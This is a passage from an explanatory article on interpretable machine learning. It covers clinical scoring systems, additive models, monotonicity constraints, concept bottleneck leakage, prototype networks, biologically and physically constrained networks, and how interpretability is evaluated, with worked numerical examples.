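| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |

A patient who has had a seizure before and whose EEG shows a pattern repeating 2.5 times a second on one side of the brain gets 3 points, one each for the earlier seizure, the pattern and its speed. A total of 3 means a 50% risk. Without the earlier seizure, the total would be 2 and the risk 27%.

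In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals in the United States and Belgium.

| Score | Predicted risk | Patients with seizures, original data | Patients with seizures, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
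| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 (5 or more in the new data) | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The calibration error, which measures the typical gap between predicted and actual risk, was 4.0% in the new patients, up from 2.7% in the original data but below the 5% maximum the researchers had set for clinical use. Ranking accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.82 originally. The score remained accurate even though 22% of the new patients had a seizure, compared with about 13% of the original patients.

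The test has some weaknesses. The researchers worked from old medical records and assumed that anything the records didn't mention was absent. The two studies also shared several authors and one hospital, but no patients.

When scores were calculated from only the first hour of EEG recording, about 3% of patients who scored 0 and had no seizure in that hour had one later. The researchers therefore considered one hour enough for those patients, but recommended 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 for higher scores.

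The largest clear error is at a score of 2, where the predicted risk is 27% but 34% of patients had seizures in both datasets. RiskSLIM couldn't correct this because it was restricted to whole numbers. The constant in 2HELPS2B is −3, so the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), and each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. With yes-or-no items and whole-number points, the model can't predict any risk between 27% and 50%. A hospital could avoid the problem by printing the observed 34% beside the score.

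The doctors later asked for a score that was easier to use. Ustun and Rudin report that the new requirements, which included no more than four items and no more than two cut-offs for the speed of any one pattern, added 20 constraints to the search. RiskSLIM found a four-item score with a ranking accuracy of 0.80 and proved that no score meeting the requirements would fit the training data better. Allowing a fifth item raised ranking accuracy to 0.82, but doctors would sometimes have had to check many more patterns, so they decided the gain wasn't worth the extra work. They could make that choice sensibly because they were comparing the best score of each size.

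### One curve for each feature

In a scoring system, each item can only add a fixed number of points, whereas an additive model can give each feature any curve. The curve for age, for example, is the same for every patient, whatever their pulse. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is usually the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't.

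This is reasonable if the factors work independently, but experts sometimes know that two of them interact. For instance, a powerful car may increase the risk of an accident much more for a new driver than for an experienced one. The developer can then add a function of both features, *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), and display it as a heat map. Developers rarely go beyond pairs, because a chart of three features combined is hard to read.

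An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves from many tiny decision trees. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and co-workers developed the underlying method in 2012 and 2013. Suppose it has to predict deaths in a hospital where 11% of patients die. This example uses percentages to keep the arithmetic simple, but the real algorithm uses log-odds.

1. The algorithm starts by predicting 11% for everybody.
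2. It fits a tiny tree to the errors, using only age. Say that half the patients are under 65 and 3% of them die, while 19% of the others die. The tree splits at 65 and finds errors of −8 and +8 percentage points.
3. It adds only a small part of this correction to the curve for age, perhaps a tenth. The curve is now −0.8 below 65 and +0.8 above.
4. It fits another tiny tree to the remaining errors, using only pulse, and continues through all the features in turn.
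5. It returns to age and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. If no other feature explained the difference, the curve for age would reach about ±5.2 after ten cycles and approach ±8 after many more.
6. It adds up all the trees for age, which gives a single curve with many small steps, and does the same for each of the other features.
7. It looks for pairs of features that explain the errors that remain, and learns a surface for each of the best pairs in the same way.

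The small corrections matter when features overlap. If the algorithm made the full correction for age at once, it would attribute any effect that age shares with, say, kidney function entirely to age, because age came first. With small corrections, it divides the shared effect between the two features. The final model may contain the results of thousands of trees, but nobody has to read them, because the curves include everything the trees contribute.

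### The model that thought asthma was protective

The best-known case for making such curves visible began in the 1990s, when researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a method that learned if-then rules from the same data produced a rule that predicted a *lower* risk of death for patients with asthma.

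Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthmatic patients were less likely to die of it was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have withheld the treatment that had kept asthmatics alive.

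The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, since it trained on the same records. The researchers could have tried to remove the effect of asthma from it, but they were more worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had low death rates because doctors treated them aggressively. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose the less accurate logistic regression.

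Caruana, Lou and co-workers returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained an additive model, which also included terms for some pairs of features, on records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. The graph for asthma showed its mistaken benefit as a negative contribution to the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Doctors could look through all the graphs, so nobody had to guess in advance which features to check.

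Doctors could also correct the model without retraining it. Suppose that a patient's other features give log-odds of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%, and that asthma contributes −0.4. The table shows what happens if doctors edit that −0.4. The values are illustrative.

| Contribution of asthma | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as the model learned it | −2.6 | 7% |
| 0, if doctors remove the effect | −2.2 | 10% |
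| +0.4, if doctors decide that asthma raises the risk | −1.8 | 14% |

Such an edit is easy to make but hard to check. Doctors can't use the records to determine whether +0.4 is the right number, because the records contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care. They can't check it on held-back test data either. The patients in that data received the same treatment as those in the training data, so a correct edit would make the model look less accurate.

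An edit may also fix only part of the problem. Some asthmatics have chronic lung disease, so the curve for lung disease may reflect some of the benefit of intensive care. Deleting asthma from the data before training would shift even more of that benefit to related features. It's therefore better to train the model with asthma included and then remove the false effect, though the related curves still need checking.

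The most serious risk is that experts "correct" something true. A doctor who expects every curve to look sensible could erase a discovery, or a warning about how the hospital treats certain patients. Before changing a curve, doctors should have an explanation for its shape that they can check against other evidence. In the asthma case they had one, because they knew how hospitals treated those patients.

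### Effects that go in one direction

Doctors could instead have required, before training, that asthma never lower the predicted risk. This is called a monotonicity constraint. It is easy to impose on a scoring system because the algorithm only has to be limited to zero or positive points for asthma. For a curve, each value must be at least as high as the one before it.

Such a constraint protects against chance patterns as well as misleading ones. If few patients in the data are aged 83, a couple of unexpected recoveries could make the model's estimated risk dip at that age. A doctor who knows that risk rises with age can rule out the dip without knowing how steep the curve should be.

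Adding a penalty for violating a constraint does not guarantee that the model will satisfy it, as Barbiero and colleagues found with symmetries, because the algorithm may leave a small violation to get a better fit. An alternative is a lattice, which stores a curve's values at a few fixed points and connects them with straight lines. The curve never falls as long as no stored value is lower than the one before it.

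Suppose training has produced the values 0, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.40. The drop from 0.20 to 0.15 breaks the rule, so the algorithm replaces the values with the closest permitted ones, 0, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.40. It repeats this correction after every training step, so the finished curve satisfies the rule everywhere, not just for the cases in the data.

### An insurance model built from actuaries' requirements

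Insurers have to justify their prices to regulators and customers, so they often prefer simple statistical models to neural networks. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, tried to keep the flexibility of a neural network while meeting the requirements of actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks. They define an interpretable pricing model as one that follows requirements specific to the field, so that people can easily understand cause and effect within the model. They list six requirements, three of which describe what users must be able to see:

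- The exact effect of each feature. Each feature has its own small neural network, whose output is a curve that actuaries can plot.
- The exact effect of each interaction. Every interaction involves just two features and has its own small network, which actuaries can plot as a heat map.
- The importance of each feature. The model measures how much a feature's curve varies across the training cases. A nearly flat curve hardly affects the price.

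The other three restrict what the model can learn.

To keep the model sparse, the researchers first train ten versions without interactions and select the features whose curves vary most. They then test pairs of these features, one pair at a time, and keep the pairs that most improve predictions on held-back data. Finally, they train the chosen curves and surfaces together. The actuary decides how many curves and surfaces to keep, because a slightly better prediction may not justify another chart.

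The researchers required monotonicity where actuaries know the direction of an effect. For example, a driver's bonus-malus score gets worse after claims and better after years without any. A worse score should never lower the expected number of claims, so the researchers replaced the score's small network with a lattice to enforce this.

Smoothness prevents prices from jumping for no good reason between, say, drivers aged 44 and 45. The training objective includes a penalty for sharp bends:

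ω × Σ |*s*(*x*ᵢ₊₁) − 2*s*(*x*ᵢ) + *s*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)| / *h*²,

where *s* is a feature's curve, *h* is the distance between neighbouring points, and ω sets the strength of the penalty. If *h* is 1 and the curve has the values 1, 2 and 3 at neighbouring points, the penalty is zero, because they lie on a straight line. For 1, 3 and 2, the expression inside the bars is 2 − 6 + 1, which gives a penalty of 3 before multiplying by ω.

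Laub and colleagues trained the model on 163,212 Belgian car insurance policies to predict the number of claims. The selection process kept seven of the 11 features and five pairs of features. It dropped the type of cover, the use of the car, whether the car belonged to a fleet, and the driver's sex, all of which had nearly flat curves. The curve for the bonus-malus score rose throughout, as required, and the other curves were smooth. Actuaries can inspect the whole model in 12 charts.

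One of the pairs, latitude and longitude, shows why strict additivity would have been a mistake. Once the model could combine the two, neither had much effect on its own. A heat map of both can pick out one city, while a curve for latitude can only raise the predicted risk for a whole band of the country.

The restrictions did not noticeably hurt predictions. On policies held back from training, the model's main measure of error was about 0.2% lower than an unrestricted neural network's. That gap is too small to show that the restrictions helped, particularly since it comes from a single split of the data. The evidence that the model is interpretable comes from its design and charts, not from testing whether actuaries understand them.

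A separate experiment with simulated claims shows that a restriction can distort what a model learns. The researchers wrote the true formula themselves, so they could compare it with the model's version. Two of the ten features were irrelevant, and the selection process dropped both. But the smoothness penalty flattened some real bends in one of the curves. The monotonicity constraint did no harm, because the researchers had imposed it on a feature whose true effect was monotonic.

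### When the expert is wrong

Suppose an actuary believes that drivers always make fewer claims as they get older, and requires the model to follow this pattern. In reality, claims fall with age and then rise again among the oldest drivers. The table gives imaginary claim rates for four age groups of equal size, along with the closest rates that never rise with age.

| Age | Actual claims per 100 drivers | Model's prediction |
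|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12 | 12 |
| 30–49 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 50–74 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 75 and over | 10 | 7.7 |

The model can't make the curve rise at 75, so it predicts the same average for everyone over 30. The oldest drivers pay too little and the two middle groups pay too much. The total number of predicted claims is still correct, so checking the overall average would not reveal the mistake.

If a curve is flat exactly where a constraint prevents it from turning, the constraint may be hiding a real turn in the data. Comparing actual and predicted claims within each age group gives stronger evidence. The average error across all drivers is less reliable, because if few drivers are over 75, errors in their predictions would hardly affect it.

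The most direct test is to train the model with and without the constraint and compare the results on new data. In Ustun and Rudin's comparison on the seizure data, a logistic regression had a ranking accuracy of 0.844 with no restrictions and 0.845 when its weights were required to have the signs that doctors expected. This result gave no reason to doubt the doctors' beliefs about which factors raise the risk, although a wrong belief about a rare factor might not have shown up.

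This test can mislead if the algorithm doesn't find the best model that the constraints allow. A logistic regression limited to four features reached only 0.742 on the seizure data, and the doctors might have concluded from it that a four-item score couldn't work. RiskSLIM reached 0.801 with four items and stricter constraints. With a certificate of optimality, developers know that they have the best permitted model. If that model still fits the training data badly, the constraints are too tight for that kind of model, and developers can relax them one at a time to find which one is responsible.

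An expert can be right even when the data clearly conflict with their view. If doctors had required that asthma never lower the risk of death from pneumonia, the algorithm would have set its effect to zero, the lowest value allowed. The unrestricted model would probably have predicted deaths better in held-back records, but the doctors would have been right about asthmatics who don't get intensive care. The hospital wanted to know what would happen to patients if it sent them home, and most asthmatics in its records had received intensive care. An insurer, by contrast, should normally believe the data about drivers over 75, because it wants to know how many claims drivers will make under much the same conditions as before.

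## How is expert knowledge built into neural networks?

Actuaries can require that a price never fall as a driver's record gets worse, because the record is a single number that they understand. Radiologists know a lot about what makes a tumour look dangerous, but none of it concerns the brightness of one particular pixel, so they can't set a similar rule for a mammogram. Biologists have much the same problem with a list of thousands of mutations. The network has to learn its own low-level features, so developers have to add the experts' knowledge somewhere else. Four designs do this in different ways.

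| Design | What the expert supplies | What the network learns freely | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Named concepts, with their values for the training cases | How to recognise each concept and how to combine them | The concept scores for a case, and the effect of changing one |
| Prototypes | Labels and, in some models, marks on the relevant parts of images | Which features to compare and which examples to store | Which stored example a case matched, and where |
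| Pathway-structured network | A map of which genes take part in which biological processes | The strength of each permitted connection | Which named processes affected the output most |
| Physical law | A symmetry or a conserved quantity | Everything the law leaves open | Whether the outputs obey the law |

### Concepts between the image and the answer

A concept bottleneck model computes its output in two steps:

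*x* → *ĉ* → *ŷ*, or *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

Here *x* is the input, such as an X-ray, and *g* is a neural network that turns it into scores *ĉ* for concepts that people have named. The function *f*, which is usually much simpler, computes the output from those scores alone.

Suppose an imaginary model grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3 using two concepts, each also graded from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.2 + 0.5 × joint narrowing + 0.6 × bone spurs.

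For one patient, the network gives narrowing a score of 1 and bone spurs a score of 2, so the severity is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.9. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the bone spur score to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.7. The radiologist couldn't make that correction in an ordinary network, because no single number inside it stands for bone spurs.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the bottleneck design its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though researchers had used similar models for faces and animals in 2009. They tested it on knee X-rays, using ten concepts graded by radiologists, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck model's typical error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified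 the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated the doctor by copying in the recorded concept values, so this is the improvement when every correction is right, and real doctors would sometimes make mistakes.

How well corrections work depends on how the developers train the two parts. They can train *f* on the true concept values, separately from *g*. On the X-rays, this gave the best results once all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly worse results without corrections. Or they can train both parts together by minimising

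output error + λ × concept error.

This lets the network adjust its concepts to improve its answers. When λ was 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse. The scores were still labeled with the concepts' names, but they partly represented something else.

### When a concept score carries extra information

Researchers call this problem leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. If the biopsy contains faint signs of spread, the network can encode them in the score for grade.

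Suppose the score for "high grade" is 0.80 when a high-grade tumour hasn't spread and 0.99 when it has. A doctor would read both as "yes", but *f* can learn to recommend surgery below 0.9 and whole-body treatment above it. A doctor who is certain of the grade might change 0.80 to 1. The recommendation would then switch to whole-body treatment for a patient whose cancer hasn't spread.

Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept *ĉᵢ* and the true concept *cᵢ* reveal about the correct output *y*. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, write the score for one concept as

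max(0, [*I*(*ĉᵢ*, *y*) − *I*(*cᵢ*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the output and *I* is how much of it disappears once the concept is known. If half of all patients with high-grade tumours need each treatment, then within that group the true label "high grade" removes none of the uncertainty, while the leaky score removes all of it. The leakage is 1, the maximum. Concepts can also leak information about one another.

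Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, including missing concepts, weak training on the concepts, scores that can hold too much information, and an *f* of the wrong form. Leakage is easy to overlook because, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), it doesn't directly harm a model's performance and often improves it.

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every concept to yes or no, an approach that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces to 2022. In the cancer example, 0.80 and 0.99 both become 1, so *f* receives the same value for both. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in these models, but the loss of accuracy varied greatly between datasets.

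| Dataset | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet, objects with labelled parts | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part, also objects with labelled parts | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true yes-or-no values of all 40 concepts was right only about 12% of the time. The models with graded concepts were right more than 70% of the time, so most of their accuracy almost certainly came from information that the concept labels don't contain. A user who checked only how well these models predicted the concepts would have missed this problem, because that accuracy was 98–99%.

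Other remedies keep the graded scores but limit the information they can carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes concepts for carrying information about the input that the task doesn't need. Across six types of bottleneck model and three datasets, it reports less leakage, more accurate answers and concept predictions that were at least as good. But such a penalty can't supply a concept that the experts left out.

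*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a direct test for leakage, in which the researchers randomly reassign the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels now carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. On a task with ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, and anything higher is leakage. The researchers' own model, which also learns how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

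A low leakage score can also mean that a model ignores its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck, because it predicted the answer from the image instead of the concepts. Besides measuring leakage, developers therefore need to check that changing a concept changes the output.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. Experts can rarely list every concept that matters, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga instead recommends a model that uses extra information but still responds properly to corrections. The method adds a third term to the training objective, the output error after every concept has been set to its true value, so that the model learns from corrected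 concepts throughout training.

In an experiment with only 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga gave one model 500 additional units that could carry any information. With the extra term, it identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and its accuracy rose as concepts were corrected. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs that mattered most for each species. Two versions of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared about as many.

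This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that the leaky model is just as interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That's true if the explanation must cover why a bird belongs to a species. But the output of a non-leaky model depends only on its concept scores, so a user can trace all of it, including the mistakes. In the leaky model, a user can't read the 500 additional units. This may be a good tradeoff for a birdwatcher, but a doctor would want to know that the network had detected signs of spread.

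### Right concept, wrong place

A network can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. Alshami and colleagues tested bird models on artificial images in which one feature of a bird had been swapped for another. The models had predicted about 95% of concepts correctly on ordinary photographs, with one exception at 72%, but they recognised the new feature only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance. Alshami and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised a list of concepts for each species.

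The usual way of preparing the bird data would encourage this. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, so if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. A network can then do well by recognising the species first and filling in the concept values it has learned for that species, whereas a bottleneck is supposed to predict the species from the concepts.

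Alshami and colleagues also used heat maps to estimate which pixels each concept score depended on. With one common method, only 26–40% of the highlighted evidence in the bird images fell on the relevant part of the bird. On Pascal-Part, where many parts are small, the figure was 6–7%. These numbers are rough, since another method gave 53–68% for the birds, but every method gave much lower figures for the object datasets than for the birds. A correct score for "wing" therefore doesn't guarantee that the network based it on the wing.

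### Comparing a tumour with stored examples

Prototype networks show the user which part of an image they used and what they compared it with. A prototype is a small piece of a training image, stored as a list of numbers. The network compares pieces of a new image with its prototypes and bases its answer on how similar they are.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built a model of this kind, *IAIA-BL*, to help radiologists decide whether a breast lesion needs a biopsy. Doctors recommend a biopsy if the chance of cancer is above 2%, so probabilities of 5% and 95% would, on their own, lead to the same decision. A radiologist considering skipping a biopsy needs to see the reasons behind the prediction. One of the most useful signs is the lesion's margin, or edge. A clear edge suggests a harmless lesion, while spikes radiating from it suggest cancer.

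The model works as follows:

1. A neural network divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers.
2. The model measures the squared distance *d* between each cell and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity, log[(*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)], where ε is a tiny number. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, while a distance of 9 gives only 0.1.
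3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
4. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each of three types of margin: clear, fuzzy and spiked.
5. A second weighted sum converts the three scores into a probability of cancer.

Barnett and colleagues first tried an existing prototype network designed for birds. Its accuracy was high, but it relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. A network might, for instance, detect the type of equipment or estimate a patient's age from healthy tissue. To prevent this, a radiologist marked the relevant parts of the lesion's margin on 30 images. Training penalized the model whenever a prototype matched something outside the marked area, or matched any part of an image with a different type of margin. For other images, which had only a box around the lesion, the penalty applied outside the box.

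The data included 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University. More than half of the images had margins that were obscured by other tissue or too rare to learn, which left 516 images for the three margin types. The test set had only 78 images.

| | Mammography model | Earlier prototype network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy for type of margin | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
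| Strongest evidence inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Strongest evidence on the marked part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

The model identified the type of margin correctly in 83% of the test images. For predicting cancer, its ranking accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. There were too few test images to tell whether the small gap between the two networks is real.

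The marks seem to have made the model rely less on healthy tissue, but the table doesn't isolate their effect, because the new model also averages nine similarities where the earlier one used only the highest. The figures for the ordinary network come from heat maps made after the fact, which may misrepresent how it works. Even in the new model, 59% of the strongest evidence lay outside the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant.

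A better test would be to change the misleading cue and check whether the predictions get worse. Koh and colleagues did this for concept bottlenecks by pasting each bird species onto one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The bottleneck models were wrong about 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Barnett and colleagues suggested testing their method on data with known misleading cues, but left that to future work.

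Radiologists can check which stored lesion the model used and which part of the new lesion it matched. They can also delete prototypes that make no medical sense, and the final model has 11 of the original 15 prototypes. But they can't check why two parts count as similar, because that depends on 512 unnamed numbers. Two spiked edges may match because of their spikes or because of their brightness. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether people notice the difference.

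### Networks wired like a cell

Biologists often know which parts of a system interact even when they can't predict the result. *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DCell, a neural network whose connections are based on this kind of knowledge. It predicts how fast a yeast cell grows after researchers disable some of its genes. Each of 2,526 parts or processes of the cell, such as DNA repair, has its own small group of units. The Gene Ontology, a catalogue that biologists maintain, lists which genes and smaller processes belong to each part or process, and each group receives input only from those.

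P-NET, which Elmarakeby and colleagues described in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021), applies the same idea to patients. It uses mutations and other genetic changes in 1,013 prostate cancers to predict whether a cancer is advanced and metastatic. Signals pass from genes to pathways, which are groups of genes that work together, and then to broader processes. Its ranking accuracy was 0.93, and it highlighted the gene MDM4, whose role the researchers then supported with laboratory experiments.

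In both networks, the biology works like a stencil. The input to the unit for pathway *i* is

Σ *mᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ*,

where *xⱼ* describes gene *j*, *wᵢⱼ* is a weight that the network learns, and *mᵢⱼ* is 1 if the gene belongs to the pathway and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the *m*s are 0, so the network has far fewer weights to learn than one in which everything connects to everything.

This makes it hard to tell whether the biology helps or only the small number of connections does. One test is to shuffle the 1s and 0s so that each pathway receives random genes, keep the number of connections the same, and retrain. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) compared 15 pathway-based models with randomised versions of themselves. The random maps generally did as well as the real ones, and in three cases better. The randomised models could also pick out genes relevant to the disease, so the real maps had no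 clear advantage in interpretation either.

A network built on a biological map can also give unstable interpretations. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023), Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET repeatedly from different random starting weights, and the ranking of important genes and pathways changed between runs. The shape of the map also biased the ranking, partly because some units have many more connections than others. A pathway can therefore look important because biologists have studied it heavily. They recommend repeating the training and comparing the results with those from artificial control data.

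So far, real pathway maps have not reliably improved accuracy or the stability of the interpretation. They give the units names, which random maps can't. But good predictions don't show that a unit called "DNA repair" represents DNA repair if the network predicts equally well when that unit receives random genes. P-NET's finding about MDM4 is convincing mainly because of the laboratory work that followed. The maps may be too incomplete or noisy to help, and better ones might change the result.

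### Laws that hold by construction

Physicists can often supply knowledge that is much more certain than a pathway map. Suppose a network predicts the forces between two bodies on a line. By Newton's third law, these forces are equal and opposite, so the total momentum never changes. An unrestricted network might predict a force of 3.1 on the first body and −2.9 on the second. The predicted total momentum would then grow by 0.2 every second and be wrong by 20 after 100 seconds.

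A designer can rule this out by letting the network *N* compute only one force, from the distance between the bodies:

*F*₁ = *N*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and *F*₂ = −*F*₁.

The sum is zero whatever the weights are, even before training. The design also fixes a symmetry, because moving both bodies ten metres to the left doesn't change *x*₂ − *x*₁ or the forces. The network still has to learn how the force depends on distance.

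The alternative is to keep the unrestricted network and add a penalty, λ(*F*₁ + *F*₂)², to the training objective. As with the symmetries that Barbiero and colleagues tested, the penalty discourages violations but rarely removes them. If the forces still sum to 0.01, the momentum is wrong by 10 after 1,000 seconds, and the error may be larger at distances that the training data didn't cover.

A penalty is the better choice if the law is only approximately true. If the bodies slide over a rough table, friction changes their total momentum, and a network that always conserves momentum can't learn that change. Gambhir and colleagues describe a general trade-off between tying a model to existing knowledge and letting it adapt.

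Architectures can conserve energy too. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski had a network learn a single function *H*(*q*, *p*), which plays the part of the energy of a system with position *q* and momentum *p*. They then calculated the motion from its slopes, d*q*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*q*. The rate of change of *H* is

(∂*H*/∂*q*)(∂*H*/∂*p*) − (∂*H*/∂*p*)(∂*H*/∂*q*) = 0,

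so *H* stays constant for any weights, apart from small errors when a computer calculates the motion in steps. But *H* is the energy that the network has learned, which may differ from the real one. The network can conserve the wrong quantity perfectly.

For the same reason, obeying a law doesn't make a network understandable. The two forces cancel for *every* possible *N*, including one with a million weights and one that gets the forces completely wrong, so a user who confirms that momentum is conserved learns nothing about how *N* calculates the force. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They consider it extremely difficult to interpret, even though its design uses the fact that parts of a protein that are close together tend to have related histories of mutation.

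A law can still make a network easier to study. In the two-body example, the law reduces the inputs from two positions to one distance, so a physicist can plot the force as a curve and see whether it falls with the square of the distance. This advantage disappears in a system with hundreds of bodies, because no single chart can show what the network has learned.

### How much is a piece of knowledge worth?

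Comparing a network with and without a piece of knowledge is harder when there are several pieces, because they may overlap. Yang and Ren (2020), in *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning*, measure each piece's contribution using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They add the pieces one at a time in every possible order, then average how much each piece improves accuracy across those orders.

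In one experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from only 100 labelled images. It could also use three facts about each of the remaining 59,900 images: that it shows exactly one digit, whether that digit is between 0 and 3, and whether it is between 0 and 6. Together, the three facts raised accuracy from 83.7% to 97.8%. The 0–6 fact added 12.8 percentage points when added first, 9.6 after the one-digit rule, 5.1 after the 0–3 fact, and 3.8 when added last. It averaged 8.0 points across the six possible orders, two of which put it first and two last.

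The table gives the values for all three pieces, calculated from Yang and Ren's accuracy figures. In the last column, 10% of the 0–6 hints are wrong.

| Knowledge | Value in percentage points | Value with some wrong hints |
|---|---|---|
| Each image shows one digit | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Whether the digit is 0–3 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Whether the digit is 0–6 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The faulty hint was still the most valuable of the three, so an expert who is wrong a tenth of the time can be worth consulting, at least when labels are scarce. But two of the three are closer to partial labels than to knowledge of a field, because someone has to supply them for every image. The method also measures the value of knowledge only by its effect on accuracy. A conservation law that keeps a model's predictions sensible outside the training data would score low if the test data resembled the training data.

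The calculation requires a training run for every combination of pieces of knowledge, so the number of runs grows quickly. Three pieces require eight runs, and ten would require 1,024. Yang and Ren suggest sampling some of the orders at random.

### When a model supplies the concepts

Concept bottlenecks usually need an expert to label every training image, which is often their main cost. Many developers now use a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text, to label the images instead. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that this works only if the concepts have names in ordinary language and the model has enough knowledge of the field to recognise them. Even then, bottlenecks built this way tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

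The labels can be wrong even for a concept as simple as "red". When Barbiero and colleagues tested Moondream2 and Qwen2, both models failed to rank copies of a handwritten digit by redness, even though the researchers took the majority of three answers for each pair. They also tested CLIP, another widely used model, by measuring how closely its internal representation of each copy matched its representation of the word "red".

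All three models got the order wrong, often in different ways. A bottleneck trained on such labels could achieve excellent concept accuracy by reproducing them, even if no person would recognise its concept of "red".

Moondream2 made the most mistakes, and the reference images that corrected them, sorted from least to most red, were in effect prototypes. If one new image is closest to the third reference and another is closest to the seventh, the one closest to the seventh is redder. Because this worked without retraining, Moondream2's internal representation must already have contained the information about redness, and the errors probably arose when the model turned that information into an answer.

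The repair covers one concept in one model, using very simple images, and someone has to know the correct order of the reference images. Anyone can order them by redness, but ordering them by the spikes on the edge of a tumour would take a radiologist. Still, sorting a few reference images is much less work than labelling thousands.

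## How can interpretability be tested, and does it help people decide?

Like many researchers, Laub and colleagues didn't test whether actuaries understood their insurance model. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe how researchers declare that a class of models, such as rule lists, is interpretable, then present an algorithm that finds good models in that class. They call this a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". It is enough to judge three rules more interpretable than a neural network, but not to choose between ten short rules and five long ones. A hospital also can't use it to find out whether doctors who can read a model will make better decisions with it.

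### Three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by who takes part and what they have to do.

| Level | People | Task | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | None | Calculate a proxy measure, such as the number of rules | The model is simpler by a stated definition | Whether anyone finds it easier to understand |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task, such as predicting the model's output | People can follow models of this form | Whether this helps specialists do their work |
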